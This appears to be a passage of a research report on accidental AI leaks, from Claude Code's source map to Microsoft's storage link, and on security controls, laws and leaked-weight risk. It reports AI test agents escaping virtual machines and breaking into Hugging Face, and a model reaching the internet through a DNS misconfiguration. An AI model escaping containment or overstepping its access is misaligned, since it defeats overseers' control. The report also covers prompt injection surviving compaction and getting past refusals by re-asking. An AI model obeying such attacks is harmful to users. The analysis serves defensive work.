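### How Anthropic explained the leak

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said the leak involved no sensitive customer data or credentials.

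Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said on X that releasing the program involved a few manual steps and that the team had done one of them incorrectly, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026). ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* quotes him as saying that such mistakes are never an individual's fault and come from "the process, the culture, or the infra". Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that he also said nobody had been fired and that the team would add more automation and have Claude check the results.

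Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The denial isn't altogether reassuring, because if the team followed its normal process apart from one botched step, nothing else in that process stopped the file from going out.

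NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* instead emphasised a known bug in Bun that could create source maps even when developers had switched them off. NodeSource sells software for monitoring programs of this kind. Cherny's explanation mentions only the manual step. The bug might explain why the map existed but, as NodeSource acknowledged, the team would still have had to let it into the package.

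Anthropic had made a similar mistake before. Nolan reported that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025 and that the company then removed that version. Anthropic still had a much more widely noticed leak 13 months later.

### What the code revealed

The leaked code was for Claude Code's harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, lets it use tools such as a file editor, and decides which actions need the user's permission. Some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness rather than the model, so the code was valuable to competitors even without the weights.

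InfoQ described about 40 tools with separate permission controls, a system for running several AI agents in parallel, and another for remembering information between sessions. NodeSource counted 44 switches for features that Anthropic had finished but not released. One of these features, KAIROS, would let Claude Code keep working in the background without waiting for instructions. Cherny said the company was still undecided about it and that it never releases most of its experiments.

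It isn't clear how much of this competitors could already have learned. Anyone who had installed Claude Code had the compact JavaScript, and a commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the model's instructions were readable in it. Axios noted that outside developers had already worked out much of how the program worked, and considered the list of planned features the main news. The original code was still far easier to study, because it had the engineers' naming, comments and file structure.

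Some of the leaked code was meant to stop other companies from training models to imitate Claude, a practice called distillation. The Hacker News reported that Claude Code could add descriptions of fake tools to its requests, so that a competitor who collected the traffic to train its own model would be training on false information. Competitors can now look for the fake tools and remove them, so the leak may have made distillation slightly easier. It revealed no passwords and nothing about the values of Claude's weights.

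Attackers could also study the code for weaknesses. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page, and language models sometimes obey them. Straiker, an AI security company, warned that attackers could now see how Claude Code shortens a long conversation to fit the model's memory, and could write hidden instructions that survive the shortening. Straiker did not describe an actual attack of this kind.

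### How the copies spread

People copied the code to GitHub within hours, and Anthropic asked GitHub to remove it on copyright grounds. According to *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion*, a French news article, GitHub applied the request to about 8,100 repositories. These wrongly included some belonging to developers who had only copied material that Anthropic itself had published.

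A spokesperson said the repository Anthropic named was connected to the company's own public repository, so the request spread to other copies in the same network. GitHub had also applied Meta's notice about LLaMA to a whole network of copies. Anthropic withdrew its request for all but one repository and 96 copies of it, and GitHub restored the rest. Other copies of the leaked code stayed online on GitHub and on Codeberg, a site based in Germany.

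This episode shows how easy it is to overstate the size of a leak. Freire (2026) wrote in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* that Anthropic's requests removed more than 8,000 copies of the leaked code. But Anthropic's revised request covered only 97 repositories, and at least some of the other repositories had never contained the leaked code.

The figures for the code's popularity have a similar problem. The Hacker News reported that one repository had 84,000 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and 82,000 forks, or copies made on GitHub. Those numbers may partly reflect interest in a rewritten version. Sigrid Jin, a student, used AI to translate the program into Python within hours of the leak. Freire said this project, claw-code, gained 100,000 stars in a day.

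The translation was still available after the takedowns. Anthropic may not have a legal right to get it removed, because AI reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code and US copyright law protects only work by human authors. Freire, a lawyer, thought Anthropic might still have a valid claim, but with significant caveats.

### Malware disguised as the leaked code

Criminals took advantage of the publicity within a day. Trend Micro found GitHub pages advertising the leaked code with "unlocked enterprise features", some of which appeared near the top of Google's results for the leak. Running the program in the downloaded archive installed two pieces of malware. Vidar stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the tokens that keep people logged in to websites. GhostSocks let the criminals send internet traffic through the victim's computer.

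Trend Micro used related keywords to search for repositories created within seven days of the leak. It found 104 and confirmed that two, or about 2%, distributed malware. The share of visitors who encountered malware could have been much higher or lower, depending on how many people visited each page. Trend Micro did not report how many people installed the malware.

The criminals didn't need Anthropic's code, and the leak did not cause their campaign. Trend Micro thought the same group had been active since February and had imitated more than 25 software brands. Without the leak, the group would probably have used another popular name, though perhaps with less success.

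Anthropic appears to have registered five npm packages with the same names as internal components of Claude Code to keep attackers from using those names, according to The Hacker News, which had first attributed the packages to attackers. Someone trying to build the program from the leaked code might have downloaded the packages by accident, and an attacker who owned them could have added malicious code later.

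An unrelated attack happened on the same day. For about three hours on 31 March, npm carried malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library that Claude Code depends on and that has no connection with the news site. People who installed or updated Claude Code during those hours may have received a program that gave an attacker control of their computer. Any infections came from the library rather than the packaging mistake, so the attack does not count as a second Anthropic leak. InfoQ treated the two incidents as a coincidence.

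### 302.ai's open storage

The 302.ai exposure in 2026 involved much more personal information than either of Anthropic's. Cybernews found 17.6 million files in an open storage container that the chatbot reseller had on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Images, video and audio made up about 22.3 of the 22.72 terabytes, and Cybernews suspected that much of this was AI-generated material of little value. The container also held more than 144,000 chat logs, less than 1% of the files. Some of the logs included users' home addresses, contact details and dates of birth.

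The exposure also affected customers of 302.ai's business users. One company, a well-known maker of sex dolls, had used the service to run a customer support chatbot, and the exposed logs included the chatbot's conversations. The company's customers may never have heard of 302.ai, and they had no way to check how it stored their messages.

This was user data. Cybernews did not report that 302.ai had trained a model on it.

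Cybernews discovered the container on 2 August 2026, contacted 302.ai on 11 August, and found the container closed on 8 September. The files were open for up to 37 days after the discovery and for an unknown time before it. Anthropic had closed its website files the day Fortune contacted it, and Microsoft had revoked its link within two days. Cybernews had no evidence that criminals downloaded the data, but warned that others could have found the container as easily as its researchers did.

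### What incident counts can show

Sources count even one company's incidents differently. Axios said the March leak was the second time Claude Code's source had become public, while InfoQ said it was reportedly the third mistake of this kind. Trend Micro called it Anthropic's second major source exposure, but counted the Mythos leak as the first, and that leak exposed documents rather than source code. Counting every accidental disclosure by Anthropic would give yet another total.

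Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of releases. Suppose two teams each make a serious packaging mistake in one release out of every 500. If one team releases an update every day, its chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 1 − 0.998^365, or about 52%. If the other releases one a month, its chance is 1 − 0.998^12, or about 2%. The first team would probably have the worse record, even though both were equally careful with each release.

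Outsiders publicised all three 2026 exposures described here: a journalist and the researchers she consulted, a user of X, and a news site's research team. The public record therefore depends on where outsiders look. Millions of people use or follow Anthropic's products, so a mistake in one is unlikely to stay secret for long, but a small company might leave a storage container open for years without anyone noticing.

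Reported cases could also rise without companies becoming more careless. Nolan pointed out that AI programming tools can search public storage automatically and recognise patterns in file names that a person might miss. More people can now look for exposed files, and each can check more places.

Many of the people who report these mistakes have something to sell. For example, Trend Micro used its account of the Claude Code leak to promote a product for supervising AI agents. That is a reason to be cautious about its predictions and recommendations, but there is little reason to doubt that the leak happened, since Anthropic confirmed it and anyone could inspect the package. The 302.ai figures are harder to check because the container is closed and the company had not replied to Cybernews when the article came out.

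Leaked passwords and keys are easier to count than other exposures because a researcher can search a fixed set of companies or web pages and test which secrets still work. The total depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a leak, since one key copied onto 1,000 pages could count as one leak or as 1,000. It also doesn't reflect severity, because a key to an empty test account would count the same as one that lets a stranger overwrite a company's models. A successful test shows that somebody could have used the key, but doesn't show that anybody did.

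## Which controls would have prevented these exposures?

Inexpensive checks would probably have prevented the Microsoft exposure and both of Anthropic's lapses in March 2026. The LLaMA and miqu leaks were harder to prevent because Meta and Mistral deliberately gave the files to outsiders, and a developer's security has little effect on what recipients do with them. Only keeping the weights on the developers' own servers would have reliably prevented those two leaks.

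### Narrow links and separate storage

In Microsoft's case, limiting the signed link to the model files would have helped more than making it expire sooner. Such a link would have kept the backups private even if it had worked until 2051, whereas a one-week link to the whole account would still have exposed everything for a week.

Short lifetimes are also less convenient. The researchers would have needed 153 consecutive seven-day Azure tokens to cover the 1,069 days their links were online, although a program could have replaced the link every week.

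A company can restrict account tokens centrally instead of relying on each employee to choose the right settings. Wiz suggests blocking the Azure operation that reveals a storage account's keys, since nobody can sign an account token without one. The company then changes the existing keys, which cancels any tokens signed with them. Employees can still create the kind of token that expires within seven days. Teams whose software uses the account key have to change how it logs in.

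With a separate account for public files, a mistake in the public account can't expose files in the private one. Staff copy a file across only when they decide to publish it. This would have protected Anthropic's drafts as well as Microsoft's backups. It also makes mistakes easier to notice. If an employee forgets to copy an image, the web page has a gap and somebody complains, whereas nothing looked wrong when an employee forgot to mark a draft as private in Anthropic's system. Staff do have to take an extra step for each file they publish.

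### Secret scanning and dismissed alerts

Secret scanning can search code that is already public, or it can block an upload until the author removes the secret. Blocking is safer because a stranger may copy a secret soon after it appears. Wiz also recommends scanning websites and mobile apps, since companies publish tokens there.

Microsoft's scanner found the link, but the company dismissed the alert as a false positive. One remedy is to have a second person review each dismissal. Suppose each reviewer dismisses one dangerous alert in 20. If they make mistakes independently, both would dismiss only one in 400. But their mistakes might not be independent, because a download link for public models would look harmless to both.

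A better remedy would be a program that checks the settings in the link. It could prevent anyone from dismissing an alert about a token that covers a whole account, allows changes to files, or lasts more than a year. Microsoft's second token did all three. Employees with a good reason for an unusual link would have to ask for an exception, which would be somewhat annoying.

### Checking what a release contains

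A project on the npm registry can list either the files to leave out of its package or the files to include. Claude Code's list of files to leave out didn't cover source maps, so one ended up in the package. If the team had listed the files to include instead, a new kind of file would have stayed out until somebody added it to the list.

An automated check can unpack the finished package, compare its contents with a list of approved files, and stop the release if it finds anything else. It has to examine the finished package because the bundler creates the source map, so the map isn't among the files that engineers write. The check takes seconds, but engineers must update the list when they add a file. Anthropic had exposed Claude Code's source in a similar way in February 2025, so it had 13 months to add such a check before the March 2026 exposure. It isn't publicly known whether the company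 added a check that failed or never added one.

An automated program could have found Anthropic's unpublished web files. It would visit the storage system without logging in, list every file it could open, and flag those that no published page used. The same program would have found 38 terabytes of data through Microsoft's link, which the researchers expected to share only a few image-recognition models.

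Software can also check that somebody has approved a release. In 2024, Microsoft's WizardLM team released a model after forgetting a required safety test. An upload key that worked only after the safety board recorded its approval would have blocked that release.

### Approvals, copies and egress control

Under two-person approval, an engineer who needs the weights must state a purpose and get a colleague's approval before the system issues a temporary credential. This might have prevented the miqu leak if Mistral's customer had required it before an employee could copy the files. It would not have helped in the other four cases, because Meta shared LLaMA deliberately and the other three exposures are not known to have involved closed weights. If the colleague reads the request carefully, two-person approval could also stop an engineer from copying a frontier model into the wrong storage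 account. However, researchers have to wait for approval, which could take hours if the colleague is in another time zone.

Keeping fewer copies leaves fewer places where a mistake can happen. If each stored copy had an independent 1% chance of exposure in a year, the chance of at least one exposure would be about 5% with five copies and 39% with 50. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops but predicts that companies will scale this back. The drawback is that researchers must work on shared servers and can't keep copies wherever is convenient. The same principle applies to other files, such as the workstation backups that Microsoft could have deleted when the two employees left.

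Egress control limits how much data can leave a network, or where it can go. It suits model weights because they are so much larger than the text a model produces. Suppose a company caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second:

| File | Size | Time to copy at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | 1 terabyte | over 9 days |
| The largest miqu file | 48.8 GB | about 11 hours |
| Claude Code's source map | 59.8 megabytes | 48 seconds |

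A cap on the rate of outbound data gives security staff days to notice someone copying a large model, but much less time if that person first shrinks the model by quantising it. The cap does almost nothing to protect source code or passwords, which are small enough to copy quickly.

An ordinary mistake can also defeat egress control. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, reports that one of OpenAI's research models reached the live internet during a training run in September 2026. The model exploited a misconfigured DNS resolver, which turns website names into numerical addresses. No weight leak was reported, but the error left an opening in a network that was supposed to be closed.

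### Hosted access

With hosted access, outsiders use the model over the internet and never receive a file they could leak. But researchers then can't freely examine or modify the weights, which would have been a drawback in LLaMA's case.

A developer can give outsiders further access by running fine-tuning jobs for them, or by letting them run approved experiments on the developer's computers and take away only the results. For a customer that must keep its data in-house, as Mistral's may have needed to, the developer could use confidential computing, which relies on chips that keep data encrypted in memory while a program uses it. The customer could then run the model without being able to read the weights. All of these options are slower or more expensive than sending a file, and the developer has to pay for staff and computing power to support them.

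### What each control would have done

The table applies the controls to the five exposures. "Reduced" means that the control would have made the leak less likely or less harmful.

| Control | LLaMA | miqu | Microsoft's 38 TB | Anthropic's web files | Claude Code | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived links | Slowed the spread | No effect | Prevented | No effect | No effect | Renewing links |
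| Separate public storage | No effect | No effect | Prevented | Prevented | Little or no effect | An extra copying step |
| Secret scanning with reviewed dismissals | No effect | No effect | Shortened, or prevented if it blocked the upload | No effect | No effect | False alarms |
| Automated check of public files | No effect | No effect | Prevented, if it tested the link | Shortened | Prevented | Maintaining the list |
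| Two-person approval for weights | No effect | Perhaps prevented, if the customer used it | No effect | No effect | No effect | Waiting for a colleague |
| Fewer copies | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | No effect | Less convenient work |
| Egress control | No effect | Perhaps slowed, if the customer used it | Perhaps slowed | No effect | No effect | Blocked or slow transfers |
| Hosted access | Prevented | Prevented | No effect | No effect | No effect | Less freedom for researchers, and higher running costs |
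| Logs and individual marks | Perhaps traced | Perhaps traced | Traced, if logging was on | Perhaps traced | No effect | Storage fees and extra work |

Some entries depend on facts that the companies haven't published. Separate storage would have helped with Claude Code only if the original code was in an open archive rather than in the source map. The entries for miqu assume that the employee copied the files from the customer's computers.

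Logs and watermarks help only after an exposure. According to Wiz, Azure's logs show a token and its permissions only after somebody uses the token. An administrator could therefore check the logs and miss a dangerous link that nobody has used yet.

No single control would have prevented all five exposures. The three exposures of a company's own files have inexpensive remedies, most of which take decisions away from individual employees.

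### RAND's five security levels

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five levels of security for model weights. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures that also help against mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, and giving staff only the access they need |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, training on configuration errors |
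| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that makes weights hard to copy, rules enforced by code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Tighter versions of the lower levels' measures |

RAND's security levels are defined by the attackers a company can stop, so none of them measures how well the company prevents accidents. RAND covers accidents indirectly, because incorrect configuration and extra copies are among the weaknesses it expects attackers to exploit. Most of the measures that would help prevent mistakes appear by SL3, below the levels meant to stop foreign intelligence agencies.

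SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels designed to stop insiders, who RAND warns are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The main remedies at SL3 are to reduce the number of people with access to the weights and to make those who still have access use software that doesn't let them copy the files. The software restriction protects against careless employees as well as dishonest ones. SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security, so that one mistake isn't enough to expose the weights.

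RAND's security levels apply wherever the weights are, including on a customer's computers. A developer with SL3 security on its own systems therefore loses much of the benefit if it sends the weights to a customer with weaker security. By this standard, Meta would have had to inspect the security of every laboratory that received LLaMA. But RAND excludes models whose weights don't need protection, and Meta might have argued that LLaMA was one of them.

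The levels also exclude source code and unpublished documents, both of which Anthropic exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly fill this gap with five similar levels for the techniques used to build AI systems. They identify 44 ways an attacker might obtain such techniques, compared with RAND's 38 for weights.

RAND says its lists are a starting point, not a complete standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the highest security level into detailed requirements for AI data centres. It is designed to interfere with researchers' productivity as little as possible.

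### What the leading developers say they do

Some of the most relevant controls are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025 for its new model Claude Opus 4. The company said these included more than 100 security controls, among them two-person authorisation for access to weights and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. It aimed them mainly at criminals and other non-government attackers, and shortly before activation it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers.

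These controls were in place when Anthropic exposed its web files and Claude Code's source ten months later. The controls protect weights, and neither lapse involved any, so the lapses aren't evidence that the controls failed. But they show that a company can have strict rules for its weights and still make simple mistakes elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes how the company protects weights in its research systems. According to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training*, more than one person must approve access, and network controls allow traffic only to destinations chosen in advance. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes a later OpenAI statement that also mentions programmes to detect risky insiders.

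OpenAI's 2026 posts address a different problem. In July, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, and it then tightened its systems to keep its models from reaching the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had reduced "standing privileges", meaning permanent access that employees or programs hold even when they don't need it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company was training frontier models behind barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet.

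These barriers should also make some human errors harder. An engineer can't accidentally upload weights to a public website from a computer that has no route to it. But OpenAI must still move finished models to the servers that customers use, and somebody could make a mistake while doing so.

OpenAI said in August that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many tasks were still on hold until staff moved them to safer systems. Monitoring the models took computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used. Most of this burden came from containing capable AI agents, so a company that wanted only to prevent staff mistakes would face much less of it. Physically disconnecting data centres would be a greater burden. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that research teams would then have to work at data centres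 around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify it.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with RAND's SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and RAND's SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Meta's February 2025 framework is less specific. If a model poses a critical risk, Meta says it will stop development, limit access to a small number of experts, and protect the model against theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable.

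These are all the companies' own statements, and there is much less outside evidence. OpenAI said that a security consultancy had tested its research systems, but a successful test at one time is weak evidence about later mistakes. OpenAI itself ran the tests described in its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and they found real weaknesses. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI's test agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and that the company fixed the flaws.

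The newsletter thezvi reported in autumn 2026 that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack workspace through flaws in other companies' software. Controls on weight files don't protect the research ideas and passwords that a company's messages may contain. No public audit seems to have tested how well any leading developer prevents accidental releases.

### What the law requires

California and New York both require large AI developers to publish a plan for securing their weights, but neither state requires them to report a leak that has hurt nobody. The European Union's rules come closer to covering accidents.

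California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an engineer left a frontier model in an open storage account and a stranger downloaded it, the access would probably be unauthorised, but the company wouldn't have to report it under this definition unless someone was hurt as a result.

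A leak could also be reportable if it led to harm from what the law calls a catastrophic risk. This covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from an incident in which a model, for example, helps create a biological weapon. Here too, the duty to report begins after the harm, too late to warn anyone about the leak.

The law's planning requirement is broader. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised "transfer by internal or external parties". This wording doesn't mention intent, so it seems to cover an employee who uploads a model by mistake. The developer must also follow its own framework, so a company that promised two-person approval and leaked a model because it skipped that step could break the law even if nobody was hurt.

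New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered inadvertent release of weights as well as theft, if the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* summarises this provision as "compromise or release of model weights", and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to weights. Under that version, a developer might have had to report a serious leak before anyone was injured.

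The governor negotiated changes before signing that version in December 2025, and lawmakers introduced them in January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The New York State Legislature's replacement text uses California's definition, which requires death or bodily injury, and copies California's clause on securing unreleased weights.

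New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, down from the original maximum of $10 million, and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties also apply when a large developer breaks its own framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

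Both states apply these rules only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A common estimate, six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, puts its training at about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, or roughly half of 1% of the threshold. The laws also wouldn't have required a report on the Microsoft or Anthropic exposures, since no frontier weights are known to have leaked in them.

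The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and its preamble says that developers should consider "accidental model leakage" as well as theft. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it commit to protecting their models against theft and unauthorised release or access. They must record every device and location that holds unreleased weights, which would help them find forgotten copies. The security commitment doesn't apply to models less capable than one the public can already download.

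The code's reporting rule is less clear about accidents. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days, even if nobody was hurt. A stranger who downloads weights from an open storage account has arguably exfiltrated them. But a company that published the wrong file itself might say that no breach occurred.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused, so Meta must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's security requirement.

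## Could an ordinary mistake cause a catastrophic exposure?

An ordinary mistake could cause a catastrophic exposure if it released the weights of one of the strongest closed models or let strangers alter model files that many people use. None of the three main cases led to a known catastrophe, but that is weak evidence that the same practices would be safe with more capable models.

Once LLaMA and miqu were online, any criminal or terrorist could get a copy. No catastrophe followed, most likely because neither model could help much with mass harm. In Microsoft's case, the main danger was instead that somebody would alter the exposed models. The link stayed public for almost three years, and the company may have been lucky that no attacker is on record as having found it.

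Models have since become much more capable. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that government risk teams in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack.

### Estimating the risk from leaked weights

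A rough estimate of the yearly risk multiplies four numbers:

yearly risk = chance of exposure × chance that a dangerous actor gets a working copy × added chance of a catastrophic attack per year × years the advantage lasts

The chance that a dangerous actor gets a working copy depends on how the weights leak. It is close to 100% if somebody posts them as a torrent, but could be low if an engineer leaves a storage account open for two days. Encryption reduces the chance further, because a stranger who downloads an encrypted file also needs the key. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger encryption among the new protections for the company's most capable models.

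A leaked model raises the chance of an attack only to the extent that it helps attackers more than models anyone can already download. That advantage lasts until a public model can do the same thing.

All the numbers in this table are hypothetical:

| | Storage account closed within days | Weights posted publicly | Weights posted publicly, with an ability that open models take a year to match |
|---|---|---|---|
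| Chance of exposure in a year | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that a dangerous actor gets a working copy | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Added chance of a catastrophic attack per year | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| How long the advantage lasts | 4 months | 4 months | 1 year |
| Yearly risk | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even a small risk could matter a great deal. If the attack would kill a million people, a yearly risk of 1 in 30,000 means an average of about 33 deaths a year from one developer. But if the model adds nothing to what attackers can already do, the risk is zero even if a leak is certain. LLaMA was probably close to that case.

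Nobody has measured any of these numbers for a frontier model. The added chance of an attack is especially uncertain. Estimating it at 0.01% instead of 1% would make the calculated risk 100 times lower, and the public record isn't enough to tell which estimate is right.

The numbers also affect one another. Developers guard their most dangerous models more carefully, which makes exposure less likely, but more people would look for those models if they leaked. The harm may also outlast the advantage, because an attacker could use a leaked model to find security flaws in the first month and exploit them a year later.

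### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

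This method favors open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

The four-month estimate may be badly wrong for a particular dangerous ability, because the index averages over many skills. An open model can match a closed one overall while being much worse at biology or hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate from October 2026 that put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Anthropic announced Mythos 5 in June, so with a four-month lag, open models would have caught up with it in October. Instead, the best open model was only as good at hacking as closed models had been by about April.

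Even within hacking, the lag depends on the task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026. On short exercises, it matched a closed model released four months earlier, but on simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considered the network result less certain because it came from fewer tests.

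Hacking ability also improves in jumps. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever increases, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would make similar gains. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open model when it came out.

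Public tests may also make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune their models for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, some private testers run open models through outside hosting companies, and the analysis acknowledges that poor hosting may make the gap look larger than it is.

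Finally, Epoch can only count models that have enough public test results. If a developer accidentally exposed a model months before releasing it, the advantage would last that much longer. It could also last longer if the developers of open models deliberately left out the dangerous ability, for example by removing virology papers from the training data.

### What developers say about their strongest models

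Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 says that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop them. But the company said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

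Its strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Two of the three non-expert pairs beat all three expert pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

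Six pairs are too few to show much about expertise in general, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. In another exercise, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. The testers also found that the model was weak at producing original ideas and that its assessments of its own plans were too optimistic. It could probably speed up a capable weapons team's work, but a leak would not have let just anyone build a new pathogen.

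OpenAI's main concern was hacking. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal

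In expert tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to give an ordinary user account full control.

Both companies' claims are credible, though outsiders can't check every detail. The companies were describing their own products, and a frightening result can serve as advertising. But they also had to add safeguards that annoyed paying customers because of what they claimed, and AISI had already found large jumps in its independent tests of earlier models from both companies. Both had newer versions by autumn, so a leak could now expose something more capable than these two models.

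### What someone with the weights could do

Anthropic sells the same model, with identical weights, in two forms. Mythos 5 goes to a small number of trusted partners, while anyone can use Fable 5. Unlike Mythos 5, Fable 5 runs with extra programs called classifiers, which look for dangerous requests about subjects such as biology and hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

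A leak of Fable 5's weights would therefore be a leak of Mythos 5. The classifiers run alongside the model on servers Anthropic controls, so someone running a copy elsewhere could leave them out.

People running a leaked copy would also escape monitoring and account bans. CBS News reported that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that Anthropic banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could not have done this if they had been running a leaked copy.

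Refusals are the one safeguard that comes with the weights, because developers train the model to refuse. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a person who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and may not even need to. When DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

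An accidental leak could also involve a version of a model that rarely refuses requests. Anthropic ran many of its biological tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, with the safeguards against harmful requests removed. If an employee uploaded that version by mistake, a recipient would not need to retrain it to stop it from refusing.

Someone with a leaked copy of a model could cause harm without meaning to. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions so that it can stop the model from doing something unauthorised, such as breaking into a system to finish a task. A hobbyist who gave a leaked copy access to the internet would probably have no such monitoring.

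The safeguards on hosted models are imperfect, so a leak would not be an attacker's only route to dangerous help. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that tests by the safety company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. But an attacker who tricks a hosted model has to avoid detection and may lose access at any time, whereas someone with the weights can keep trying in private indefinitely.

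Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It does not think states are prioritising this. An accidental exposure is dangerous partly because it could give the same access to groups that lack the skill to steal a model.

### The hardware they would need

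Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have published the sizes of these models, so suppose that one has 2 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 4 terabytes, and holding them in memory takes 50 data-centre chips with 80 GB each. Quantising them to four bits reduces this to 1 terabyte and 13 chips. Processing users' requests takes additional memory.

Few people own such equipment, but cloud companies rent it out. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, 50 chips cost $3,600 a day. That would deter most of the hobbyists who ran LLaMA, but not a state or a successful criminal gang. The user would also need engineers who could get an unfamiliar model running without the developer's software.

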